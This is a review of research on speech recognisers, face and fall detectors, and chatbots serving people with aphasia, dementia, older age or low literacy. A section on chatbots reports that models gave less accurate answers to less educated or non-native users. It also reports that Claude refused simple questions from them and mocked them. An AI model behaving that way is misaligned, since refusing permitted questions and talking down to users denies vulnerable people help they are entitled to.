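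Several repairs work on such clips. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the encoder's internal activity at run time, which cut the rate from 87% to 27% with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* reports a reduction of over 80%. Developers can also put a speech detector in front of Whisper or use its built-in silence thresholds, although Zolkepli notes that vLLM, which companies use to run the model, does not offer those thresholds. Two products built on the same version of Whisper may therefore differ in how much invented text they produce.

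A model can also transcribe too little. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data. It produced words for only 17% of room-noise clips, but it also recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 68% for the model it was based on. It produced nothing for 58% of clips of deliberately repeated speech. People with aphasia often repeat words and speak in short bursts between pauses, so training a model this way could reduce invented sentences but cause it to miss real ones.

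Zolkepli's remedy was to train on both silence with an empty transcript and synthetic voices saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best version produced words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, up from 70%. It still produced words for 48% of the real recordings without speech on which the original model had failed. The paper does not report separate results for aphasic speakers.

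### Errors by type of aphasia

Invented text is rare compared with ordinary recognition errors. In the October 2023 audit, the word error rate for aphasic speakers ranged from 12% with Rev AI to 17% with Microsoft, roughly twice the 6 to 9% for control speakers. Mei and colleagues averaged the six services for each type of aphasia:

| Group | Typical pattern | Speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
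| Control | No aphasia | 216 | 7% |
| Anomic | Fluent, with trouble finding words | 98 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | Fluent, with good understanding but difficulty repeating words | 32 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | Fluent, with many wrong words and poor understanding | 19 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | Short, effortful phrases, with better understanding | 89 | 21.5% |
| Global | Very little speech and poor understanding | 12 | 30.5% |

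The order broadly follows severity, and the ranking of services also changes with severity. Whisper was third best of the six for anomic aphasia but worst for global aphasia, so a buyer who looked only at the overall average could choose the wrong service.

Even the figure for global aphasia is far below the 52 to 69% that commercial services scored on severe dysarthria in the TORGO test. Clearer consonants may be one reason, but the selection of segments is certainly another. The researchers discarded every segment with an unintelligible word, including made-up words that ordinary spelling cannot represent, and every segment of three words or fewer. Such segments are the most characteristic of severe aphasia. People with global aphasia contributed only 97 segments, from turns in which they happened to say at least four recognisable words.

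Long pauses explain some of the errors. In the team's regression, the difference in silence between the two groups adds about 3 percentage points to the word error rate, and aphasia adds nearly 7 more when silence and background noise are held constant.

Those figures come from services that the researchers had already set up to handle pauses. Microsoft's default mode treated a long silence as the end of the recording and stopped transcribing, which led to an error rate of 79%. Switching to continuous mode made its error rate similar to the others'. Google's default model often returned nothing and had an error rate of 57%, so the researchers replaced it with a newer one. For a person with aphasia whose software used those defaults, the settings and choice of model would have caused most of the errors, and both could be fixed without new recordings of aphasic speech.

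Sanguedolce and colleagues found a higher error rate, 43.6%, when the medium-sized version of Whisper transcribed British stroke survivors describing pictures. Fine-tuning on similar speech halved it. The smaller model and different rules for selecting and cleaning the speech may all have contributed to the higher rate. Not all of the stroke survivors had aphasia, so the figure is not an error rate for aphasic speech alone. *AS-ASR* (2025) cites an earlier clinical evaluation in which Whisper's errors also rose closely with severity.

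Almost all of this evidence is in English and comes from people performing set tasks. Retelling a familiar story such as Cinderella gives the decoder a lot of help that it would not get from a person explaining a problem with their pension. *Evaluation of German Automatic Speech Recognition solutions* (2025) tested four open-source systems on aphasic speech, but used only two small sets of recordings. Newer technology is also poorly covered, since there appears to be no test on aphasic speech as broad as Moure and colleagues' comparison of 25 systems. Current services may do considerably better than the systems in these tests.

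### Understanding the reply

Even when a system transcribes the speech of a user with aphasia perfectly, the user may not be able to follow its answer. A reply with six paragraphs and a list of exceptions doesn't suit someone who loses track of long sentences. This worry is reasonable, but studies with participants have barely begun to test it.

Boston University has developed a chatbot for people with aphasia. The National Aphasia Association's *Aphasia-friendly AI Chatbot* page describes a study, due to end in August 2026, in which participants look for information about aphasia with Google and then with the chatbot. The researchers measure how easily and quickly participants find it. If everyone uses Google first, practice could explain part of any advantage for the chatbot. The study also cannot show how people cope with the long replies of a general-purpose chatbot, because participants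 do not use one.

The case report *Harnessing AI for aphasia* followed one patient who used ChatGPT to help with writing. The patient made fewer errors, produced more but shorter sentences, and reported more confidence in writing. The study measured the patient's own sentences but did not test how well the patient understood ChatGPT's.

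## Comparisons of older and younger speakers

Most older people have neither dysarthria nor aphasia, but their voices still change with age, as *Ageing Voices* (Vipperla, Renals and Frankel, 2010) describes. The lungs lose elasticity and the breathing muscles weaken, which leaves less air to speak with. The cartilages of the larynx stiffen and the vocal folds vibrate less steadily, so the voice becomes hoarse or shaky. The tongue weakens, teeth are lost and the jaw joint wears, which blurs vowels and consonants. Older people also tend to speak more slowly.

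Changes in pitch are harder to predict. *Acoustic changes of speech during the later years of life* (2020) describes three speakers whose voices deepened over the decades and then rose again after 70, but results for men vary across other studies. People also age at different rates, depending on their health, their work and whether they smoke.

The simplest way to measure how ageing affects a recogniser is to compare older speakers with younger ones, but the two groups may also differ in dialect, education and illness. Following the same people for years removes many but not all of these differences. Microphones get replaced, and people who fall ill may drop out. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) also cites evidence that moving to a place with another dialect can shift a person's vowels over many years.

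Comparing people of different ages can give different results from following the same people as they age. *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) collected speeches by 393 people in the Israeli parliament, with some people's speeches spanning 15 years. Programs trained to estimate age by comparing different people failed to track how each person's voice aged, while those trained on the same people over time did better.

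Researchers have mostly used long-running collections like this one to test speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person. *VoxAging* (Ai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on weekly recordings of 293 people over up to 17 years. In the parliamentary speeches, the best system's verification error rose from 2.15% to 4.58% over 15 years. This shows that voices change measurably, but a speech recogniser is meant to ignore who is speaking, so it won't necessarily make more mistakes.

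### The Supreme Court recordings

In *Longitudinal study of ASR performance on ageing Voices*, Vipperla, Renals and Frankel (2008) measured transcription accuracy over time using public recordings of the US Supreme Court. They trained a recogniser on 90 hours of speech from advocates, then tested it on 125 other advocates, whom they assumed to be between 25 and 55, and on seven healthy judges aged about 60 and over. The word error rate was 36.4% for the advocates and 47.8% for the judges.

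The tests also covered about 200 utterances a year from each of the seven judges, starting in 1999. Errors tended to rise with age for all seven, but the trend was statistically clear for only three. One judge's error rate rose from 61.5% at age 66 to 73.9% at 74. Another's stayed between 46% and 52% from age 79 to 86, then reached 55% at 87.

The judges were in good health, so disease is an unlikely explanation for the gap, but their job could account for part of it. All the older speakers were judges, while all the younger ones were advocates, as were the people whose speech the recogniser was trained on. Judges interrupt with questions and advocates present arguments, so the two groups may speak differently at any age. The difference in jobs can't explain why one judge's error rate rose over the years.

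Adapting the recogniser to each speaker narrowed the gap between older and younger speakers from 11.4 to 8.7 percentage points. It helped the judge with the highest error rate most, reducing hers at age 74 from 73.9% to 49.0%. Women had supplied only 13 of the 90 training hours, so the training data probably included too little speech from women as well as from older people.

In the 2010 paper, Vipperla and colleagues tested which changes in the voice matter by altering 400 recordings of younger adults to imitate one feature of ageing at a time. These features included jitter, which is unsteadiness in pitch from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer, which is the same unsteadiness in loudness.

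| Change to the recording | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Pitch lowered by 10% | 33.2% |
| Jitter added | 32.4% |
| Shimmer added | 32.1% |

The recordings with the most jitter sounded very hoarse, but the recogniser transcribed them almost as accurately as the originals. Its error rate was 40.4% for real older speakers and 30.4% for younger ones, so hoarseness and pitch could explain little of the gap.

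Articulation is a more likely explanation. The recogniser did much worse on older men's open vowels, for which the jaw drops furthest. It correctly identified one of these vowels 53% of the time for older men, compared with 68% for younger men. Nearly every speech sound from the older men was also a poorer match for what the recogniser had learned. Vipperla and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on older voices lowered the error rate by 3 to 5 percentage points, which suggests that a lack of older voices in the training data caused part of the problem.

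The doctoral thesis *Automatic Speech Recognition for ageing voices* (Vipperla, 2011) found higher error rates for older adults in three collections of speech. The gap was larger for men than for women, the reverse of the Supreme Court results. All these recognisers are long obsolete, and they got nearly a third of the words wrong even for healthy younger adults.

### Newer recognisers and healthy older speakers

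With newer systems, the gap often shrinks or reverses. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on two collections of English speech. In Fair-Speech, everyone read from the same set of prompts, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the results. In Common Voice, volunteers read varied sentences.

| Recogniser | Fair-Speech, ages 18–22 | Fair-Speech, ages 46–65 | Common Voice, teens | Common Voice, fifties |
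|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 9.7% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 5.3% | 8.9% | 13.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 3.5% | 2.8% | 9.3% | 5.2% |

On Common Voice, all nine systems did better with people in their fifties than with teenagers. On Fair-Speech, six did worse with the oldest group than with the youngest, and three did better. Whisper made more than twice as many errors on the oldest group as on the youngest, but Qwen3-ASR made slightly fewer on the same recordings. The older speakers' words were therefore recoverable from the recordings, so Whisper's extra errors came from the model or its training.

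The age groups may also differ in ethnicity or dialect. The age comparison does not adjust for either, and Black speakers had the highest error rate with every system on Fair-Speech. More importantly, the oldest group ends at 65 in one comparison and at the fifties in the other, and most of the age-related changes that worry researchers come later.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) also compared age groups, and every statistically significant difference favoured an older group over the youngest. But the second-youngest group covered ages 20 to 29 in some sets of recordings and 30 to 50 in others, and the sets came from different places and periods. The paper therefore warns against attributing the results to age itself.

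*MyMove* (2022) found that a commercial speech recogniser could transcribe a small group of older people well in everyday use. Thirteen older adults described their activities to a smartwatch in their own words, outside a laboratory. Microsoft's recogniser had an error rate of 4.93%, slightly below the 5.10% that Microsoft had reported in 2018, while Google's had 8.50%. The study had no younger group, and Microsoft's 2018 figure came from other speech, so the results don't rule out a gap between older and younger speakers.

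The other study, *Automated speech audiometry* (2023), used a Dutch recogniser to score a hearing test in which people repeat digits. The average error rate was 5.0%, with no significant difference between the younger and older halves of the group. But the older half included people as young as 42, and the difference came close to significance, so the study is weak evidence about how well recognisers work for old people.

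van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, tested current recognisers on older Dutch adults talking to a health chatbot, and found that some of what they said still produced high error rates. Without younger adults using the same chatbot, it is unclear whether age was the reason.

### Recognition errors in dementia

Cohn and colleagues compared older adults with one another, which makes it easier to separate age from illness. They ran recordings of 83 people in the United States through the small and medium versions of Whisper. The speakers had read 29 short commands to Amazon's Alexa over a video call, including "Alexa, turn the bedroom light on" and "Alexa, what time is it?"

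| Group | People | Average age | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 30 | 71 | about 12% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 28 | 72 | about 14% |
| Dementia | 25 | 78 | 32% |

The difference between the first two groups was not significant. After adjustment for age, gender, race, education and experience with voice assistants, dementia still added 14 percentage points to the error rate.

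The people with dementia were about seven years older on average than those with normal cognition, so a study that ignored their diagnosis could easily have attributed the errors to age. When the paper's statistical model included cognitive status, age had no significant effect. In a second model, which replaced cognitive status with acoustic measurements of the speech, errors rose significantly with age.

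This doesn't rule out an effect of age. The first model's estimate is compatible with anything from 2 points fewer errors to nearly 5 points more for each extra decade of age. The study also included only older adults, so it can't show how a healthy 70-year-old compares with a 30-year-old.

The effect of dementia depended heavily on the recogniser. The regression implies that dementia added roughly 22 points with Whisper's small version but only 6 with the medium one. The speech therefore still contained much of the information needed to recognise it, although the medium version may also be better at guessing a common command from a few clear sounds. Larger versions might narrow the gap further, but the researchers chose models that could run privately on a laptop.

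The gap was widest for commands that control devices and small for reminders. Device commands are often very short, such as "Alexa, play jazz", so the decoder has little context and each wrong word counts for more. A person might also need these commands to switch on a light without getting up.

Quieter speech, more shimmer and a smaller proportion of silence predicted errors, and all three were more marked in the dementia group. The smaller proportion of silence is surprising because people with dementia usually pause more. Cohn and colleagues suggest that these speakers may have paused less after the word "Alexa".

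A feature that predicts errors doesn't necessarily cause them. Adding shimmer artificially made no difference in the 2010 experiment, so in dementia shimmer may just accompany less precise articulation. But Whisper could also be more sensitive to shimmer than the older recogniser was. Quietness is ambiguous too, since a person on a video call may sound quiet because they are far from the microphone.

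The analysis did not adjust for hearing loss, which can change how loudly and clearly people speak. The recordings also lacked information about the type of dementia, so some participants may have had a form that begins with the loss of language. Some may also have had dysarthria from Parkinson's disease. The 14 points could therefore include errors caused by a speech or language disorder as well as by cognitive decline.

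Real use is probably harder than this test, because the researchers excluded four people with severe impairment, who struggled to read whole sentences, and any speech that wasn't an attempt at the command. Two participants with dementia had trouble saying the wake word. An assistant that starts only when it hears that word would have been of little use to them, even if its transcripts were accurate. Adding a start button could avoid this problem.

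### Fall detectors and real falls

Fall detectors offer a comparison outside speech. A sensor worn at the waist measures acceleration, and a program calls for help if the pattern looks like a fall. Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012) tested 13 published programs in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*. Most of the programs had been tried only on healthy volunteers falling on purpose, often onto mats.

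The programs detected an average of 57% of 29 real falls. In its developers' tests, one program had detected every simulated fall and raised no false alarms during scripted activities. It detected 83% of the real falls and raised about five false alarms a day. Across the programs, false alarms ranged from 3 to 85 a day.

The simulations had misled the developers about how people fall. Many programs checked for a hard impact and then checked whether the person was lying down. Real people fell onto beds, against walls, or onto their knees or buttocks, and some never ended up flat on the floor. Both the data and the design were at fault, since the developers had set fixed thresholds from unrepresentative examples.

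However, the study provides little evidence about age. Nearly all the recorded falls came from nine people, with an average age of 66, in studies of progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease similar to Parkinson's that causes frequent falls. The study has no real falls by healthy older people or by younger people, so it can't separate the effects of age, disease, and whether a fall was real or staged.

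Later developers used more realistic examples. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a program trained on laboratory falls that imitated how older people fall. It detected 8 of 10 real falls, with roughly one to four false alarms a day. Ten falls are too few to show that it catches more than the best earlier program. Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, used 143 real falls for both training and testing. But a 2018 review by Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, found that most development and testing had still relied on simulations.

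### Face tracking in dementia

Software that tracks faces could help carers notice pain in people who can no longer report it, but it first has to locate points around the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested seven such programs on 44 older adults with normal cognition and 42 with dementia. Their work followed a study by Taati and colleagues that found a gap between such groups.

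On front views, the programs placed the points accurately enough in an average of 80% of images of the healthy group and 64% of images of the group with dementia. All seven did worse on the group with dementia. The training photographs mostly showed young people and children with happy or neutral faces, so both groups differed from the training data, but dementia or its consequences increased the difference. The people with dementia also lived in care homes, and differences in posture, missing teeth or expressions of pain may have contributed.

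The researchers then retrained or fine-tuned four programs on images from these participants, always testing on people left out of the training. They conclude that this improved results for both groups but could not reduce the gap. Their figures are more mixed:

| Program | Healthy, before | Dementia, before | Healthy, after | Dementia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-2D | 82% | 62% | 96% | 90% |
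| AAM | 88% | 72% | 94% | 84% |
| CLNF | 72% | 63% | 88% | 76% |
| CFSS | 80% | 66% | 57% | 37% |

The gap narrowed for two programs and widened for the other two. With FAN-2D it fell from about 20 points to 6, although the program still failed more than twice as often on people with dementia. A few hundred suitable images were enough to correct most of its failures in both groups. Researchers have since also turned to artificial images, such as the faces with and without expressions of pain in *SynPAIN* (2025).

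### Age or illness

With newer speech recognisers, accuracy does not consistently fall with age among healthy people up to about 65. Dementia has a much clearer effect, even when researchers compare only older adults, and this holds for systems that analyse faces as well as speech. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from conditions that become more common with age.

There is less evidence about healthy people in their late seventies and eighties. The best sign that age itself matters is still that a recogniser from 2008 made more errors on the speech of three Supreme Court judges as they aged. A better test would give a current system the same commands, recorded with the same microphone, from younger adults and from people over 75 whose hearing and cognition had been checked.

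## Experiments that change how a question to a chatbot is written

The spelling and wording of a typed question, and what it reveals about the writer, can affect a chatbot's answer. To isolate this effect, researchers take one question with a known right answer, make several versions that seem to come from different writers, and compare the chatbot's answers. Comparing the answers real people get would not do this, because people with different levels of literacy may also ask about different things.

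Some experiments put a biography of the supposed writer before an unchanged question to test whether a model treats some kinds of people differently. Others reword the question to test whether the model answers clumsy writing as well as practised writing. Others leave out a detail, such as a symptom or a date, to test how the model handles missing information. Nearly all the experiments use biographies or rewording.

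### Stating who the user is

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies in front of multiple-choice questions. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. One biography introduced a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Another introduced Jimmy, a Texan who fixes old cars and "didn't get much schoolin'". A third, written in broken English, introduced Alexei, from a small Russian village. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered every question with each biography and without one.

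On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers. On SciQ, the drops were smaller, and they were clear mainly for Claude. The models were generally least accurate for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The rate was this high only for users who were both less educated and foreign. Claude refused 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77% from highly educated foreigners. Claude declined to tell one less educated user when ovulation usually occurs, although it answered the same question correctly for everyone else. In a manual check of refusals, the researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users and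 in under 1% of those to highly educated ones.

Jimmy and the neuroscientist differ in much more than schooling, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and nearly the same language, which differed only in education:

| Biography | Claude, TruthfulQA | Claude, SciQ | GPT-4, SciQ | Llama 3, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 76.5% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
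| American, less educated | 74.1% | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 77.4% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 66.2% | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

On the science questions, Claude's accuracy was lower for less educated users than for more educated ones, by 2.4 percentage points for Americans and 25.5 for Iranians. GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Adding any user biography lowered Llama 3's accuracy by at least 11 points, and the model did worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so the extra text probably caused much of the drop.

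Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way. They chose the design partly because some chatbots now store personal details from earlier conversations, which could put something like a biography in front of a question without the user typing it.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment exactly on current models. The closest follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), tested race and dialect but not education. It gave Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences on sensitive topics and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions the user said "I'm Black Male", and in others the instruction itself was in African-American English. The models refused more often when the user stated the identity, but almost never when the instruction was in dialect. Responses to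 the dialect were also slightly closer to the original Wikipedia text, though more negative in tone. How a model treats a stated identity is therefore a poor guide to how it treats someone who writes in the dialect without stating an identity. This matters because most people with low literacy never mention their schooling.

### Rewording medical questions

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered about 200 patient messages while keeping the medical facts. A program inserted typos or extra spaces or put everything in lower case, and Llama 3 8B rewrote the messages in hesitant or dramatic language. GPT-4 and three other models then advised each patient. A model may give different advice when it gets the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted that background variation. The figures are percentage points above it:

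| Change to the message | Changed advice on managing at home | Patients newly and wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Lower case only | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other changes in advice must have corrected about as many mistakes as these introduced. But wrongly telling a sick person to stay home is usually more dangerous than sending a healthy person to a doctor.

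The same team tested diagnosis on 1,333 case descriptions, most from medical exams. Typos lowered accuracy by about 7 points. Every other change had a similar effect, including putting the text in lower case and swapping the patient's gender where it was medically irrelevant. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret the results as general brittleness, meaning that almost any change can lead to a wrong answer. On that view, poor spellers get worse answers because their text is unusual, not necessarily because the model has inferred something about them. The exam questions are also public, so the models may have trained on the original wording and done worse once it was edited.

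The models in that study are now old. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-5.4-mini with medical exam questions from the MedQA collection. They instructed GPT-5.5 to rewrite each question for three kinds of user, keeping every clinical fact and all the answer choices. A fourth version, for an expert user, kept the original question and added instructions to reason systematically.

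| Version | Accuracy | Accuracy after automatic rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Low-literacy wording | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| Original question | 82.6% | not reported |
| Everyday wording | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Educated wording | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| Original plus expert instructions | 83.4% | 83.9% |

Before rewriting, only one of the ten possible comparisons was statistically significant. Low-literacy wording and expert instructions differed by 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9), and most of that gap probably comes from the added instructions. The low-literacy version and the original question differ only in wording, and the gap between them was 0.2 points, or two questions in a thousand, which chance could easily explain.

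The last column shows the results when another model rewrote each question in clearer and more clinical language before it reached GPT-5.4-mini, for example turning "3 HIV medicines" into "three-drug antiretroviral regimen". The rewriting model also added standard guidance on reasoning, which gave everyone part of the expert's advantage. The largest gap fell from 1.0 to 0.5 points and was no longer significant, but the original gap was so small that the fall could also be chance. With real messages, the rewriting model could misinterpret an ambiguous request and replace it with a clear question that the user never asked.

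Jin and colleagues summarise equality between groups in a single score,

$$\text{PES}=1-\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average accuracy across the versions and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The result before rewriting was 0.9959. The score needs careful reading, because large gaps barely lower it. If four versions scored 83% and the low-literacy version 73%, it would still be about 0.95.

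Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, examined whether written answers leave out something useful, which a multiple-choice test also can't measure. They took 60 low-risk medical questions, such as who can have the HPV vaccine, and wrote versions in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial style, and worded to suggest high or low health literacy. They sent 4,320 prompts to each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models almost never refused, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

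Questions with low-literacy wording got slightly less informative answers, which scored about 0.12 points worse on a 1-to-5 scale for missing substance. All five models showed a gap in this direction. The difference between the best and worst models was 0.79 points, more than six times as large. Colloquial style made no difference to this score. In English, citing an authority ("According to ADA guidelines...") also made answers about 0.12 points worse, even though it makes a user sound better informed. An effect of this size is therefore not necessarily a response to signs that the user is poorly informed.

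Some of the missing information may also have been of little use to the person asking. The scorers looked for mechanisms and thresholds as well as next steps, and someone who asks about brittle bones in plain words may not want to know how bone-dissolving cells work. But low-literacy wording also led to slightly less practical guidance, and that loss is harder to defend.

Xu and colleagues then added an instruction to keep the medical content the same for every user while adapting the language. The score for missing substance improved by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, hardly changed for GPT-5.4 and worsened slightly for DeepSeek. These averages cover every wording, so they do not show whether the gap between high and low literacy narrowed.

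*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested eighteen models in whole conversations, in which they explained discharge instructions to simulated hospital patients. GPT-4o-mini played the patients, whose profiles specified high or low health literacy. Most models communicated less clearly and with less empathy when the patient had low health literacy, though accuracy and completeness stayed about the same. Among six Qwen models, the gap in clarity grew with model size. Increasing a model's size may therefore improve its clarity more with articulate patients than with inarticulate ones.

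These scores are ambiguous because another model judged whether the language suited the patient's level of understanding. The same explanation could therefore score well for a well-informed patient and lose marks for a low-literacy one. The lower score would show that the chatbot had failed to adapt, which still matters, but not that its explanations had become less clear.

### Requests for help with writing

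Spelling and organisation might matter more when the user wants help with a letter or an email. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests that Chinese speakers had sent to chatbots and had a model translate them into English of varying quality. They set the quality of the content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling and punctuation) separately. One of the weakest versions begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". They sent 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models.

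The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers. But in a separate analysis of three models, requests with thin content, loose organisation or limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. So a user who asks for help because they struggle to organise a letter may get a poorly organised draft.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the disparity mainly to higher-level qualities rather than spelling, but their figures for overall answer quality are less clear. Each one-point improvement on a four-point scale of writing quality went with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of 0.21 points. Content and mechanics had the strongest links to answer quality, so misspelt requests got worse answers, even though the answers were correctly spelt.

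The evidence on organisation is weaker. The researchers left it out of the main analysis of quality because it overlapped too much with the other measures. When they compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, organisation had an effect close to zero.

A low content score can mean that a request is vague or underdeveloped, which is close to leaving information out. The model that judged the answers also compared each one with a good translation of the original request, so an answer could lose marks for missing a detail that the poor translation had garbled. Human reviewers rated 100 of the translations 4.13 out of 5 on average for preserving meaning, and the weaker English did not clearly lose more of it. Some of the measured effect may still come from lost meaning, but probably not most of it.

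### Why the effects differ so much in size

The gaps in these experiments range from 0.2 to 25.5 percentage points. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers changed. The largest gap appeared with a biography that combined low education with Iranian origin, in the only one of three models that reacted strongly to it. The smallest appeared when the question was reworded and no biography was included.

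The age of the models probably matters too. In Gourabathina and colleagues' diagnosis test, older models lost about 7 points to typos, while in Jin and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini lost almost nothing to low-literacy wording. Both tests drew on MedQA, so the results fit with newer models being less sensitive to how a question is written. But the older models had to produce a diagnosis themselves, while GPT-5.4-mini chose from a list, which can help a model that only partly understands the question. Typos and plain wording are also different changes. Running the 2024 biographies on a 2026 model would be inexpensive and would partly settle whether the model's age matters.

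The form of the answer also affects what a test can detect. Xu and colleagues found answers that lacked detail but contained no factual errors, so a multiple-choice test would have scored them all as correct. The best current estimate is that when a question contains all the necessary facts, low-literacy wording slightly affects the accuracy of recent models and somewhat more consistently affects how much useful detail they give. Both effects are far smaller than the gaps in speech recognition for severe dysarthria.

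### The missing user

No one with low literacy wrote the low-literacy questions in these experiments. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write them, *DischargeSim* used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the patients, and Gourabathina and colleagues used a program to insert random typos. Language models tend to exaggerate when they imitate a type of person, so the measured effects could be too large. Random typos also differ from the misspellings of someone who spells by ear.

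A more serious problem is that the imitation leaves out nothing important. A MedQA exam question typically gives the patient's age, history, symptoms and test results, followed by a list of possible answers. Jin and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to preserve all of it, because otherwise the right answer might have changed. A worried person with low literacy is more likely to write "my chest feel funny what do i do". Trials with members of the public show that real users do leave out information the answer depends on. The experiments exclude that source of error by design, so the gap in practice could be large even if they find that wording has only a small effect.

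*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) tested models on medical questions with the patient's history, examination findings or test results removed. GPT-4o remained fairly stable, while another model depended more on explicit details. But deleting a whole category from a well-written case is neater than the omissions of real people, who may mention a minor symptom and forget the important one.

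A better experiment would start with real messages from adults with low literacy. An editor would correct only the spelling and grammar of each message, then make another version that also included the facts a doctor would ask for. The difference in quality between the chatbot's answers to the original and corrected messages would measure the effect of the spelling and grammar errors, and any further improvement when the facts were added would measure the effect of leaving them out.

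### Possible causes

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings causes part of the problem. A separate reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm their existing beliefs. A chatbot could then learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated.

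For that to happen, the training conversations would have to contain clues to the rater's education, for instance because raters wrote their own questions. No experiment here tested this, but one result fits the theory. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users on the TruthfulQA questions designed to trap models, but not on the others. The theory doesn't explain why Claude refused to answer simple science questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that Claude may also have learned from ratings to withhold an answer that a user might misunderstand. Comparing the same model before and after this stage of training would test both ideas.

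The evidence about dialect is more direct. Haq and Saldías cite research in which reward models were 4% less accurate on average with African-American English and often scored mainstream English higher. This shows that ratings can favor a style of writing, but people who write in African-American English may be highly literate.

Stereotypes in the training text may be another cause. Haq and Saldías also cite work in which models expressed positive views of African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but negative ones when it only used the dialect. The evidence for low education is indirect. Claude's mockery of Jimmy and Alexei recalls stock characters from fiction, and the combined effect of low education and foreign origin looks more like a stereotype than a response to schooling. Even without stereotypes, a model may handle this kind of writing less well if it was trained on little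 of it, partly because text filters remove it.

Imitation is the best-supported explanation, because Zhou and colleagues varied the quality of requests and found matching differences in the answers. One would also expect imitation from a system that first learned to continue text in the same manner. Some of Claude's strangest replies fit this explanation. When asked how to beat inflation, it answered as if it were Alexei: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Claude may have treated the biography as a role to play. If so, the reply reflects confusion about who was speaking more than a judgement of the user.

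A person who writes in short, plain sentences may well want a reply in the same style, so imitation can be helpful. It does harm when the model also copies the person's vagueness. Xu and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling models to keep the content fixed and adapt only the language, but the mixed results suggest that one prompt will not work for every model.

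## Trials of chatbots with members of the public and low-literacy users

A reworded exam question still contains every fact needed to answer it, but a real person asking for help may leave out an essential one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that shows how much such omissions can matter. The trial gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out. Participants had to imagine being the patient, choose one of five courses of action ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

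The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. Each group gave 600 responses across ten scenarios. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

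| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full text | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, given the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
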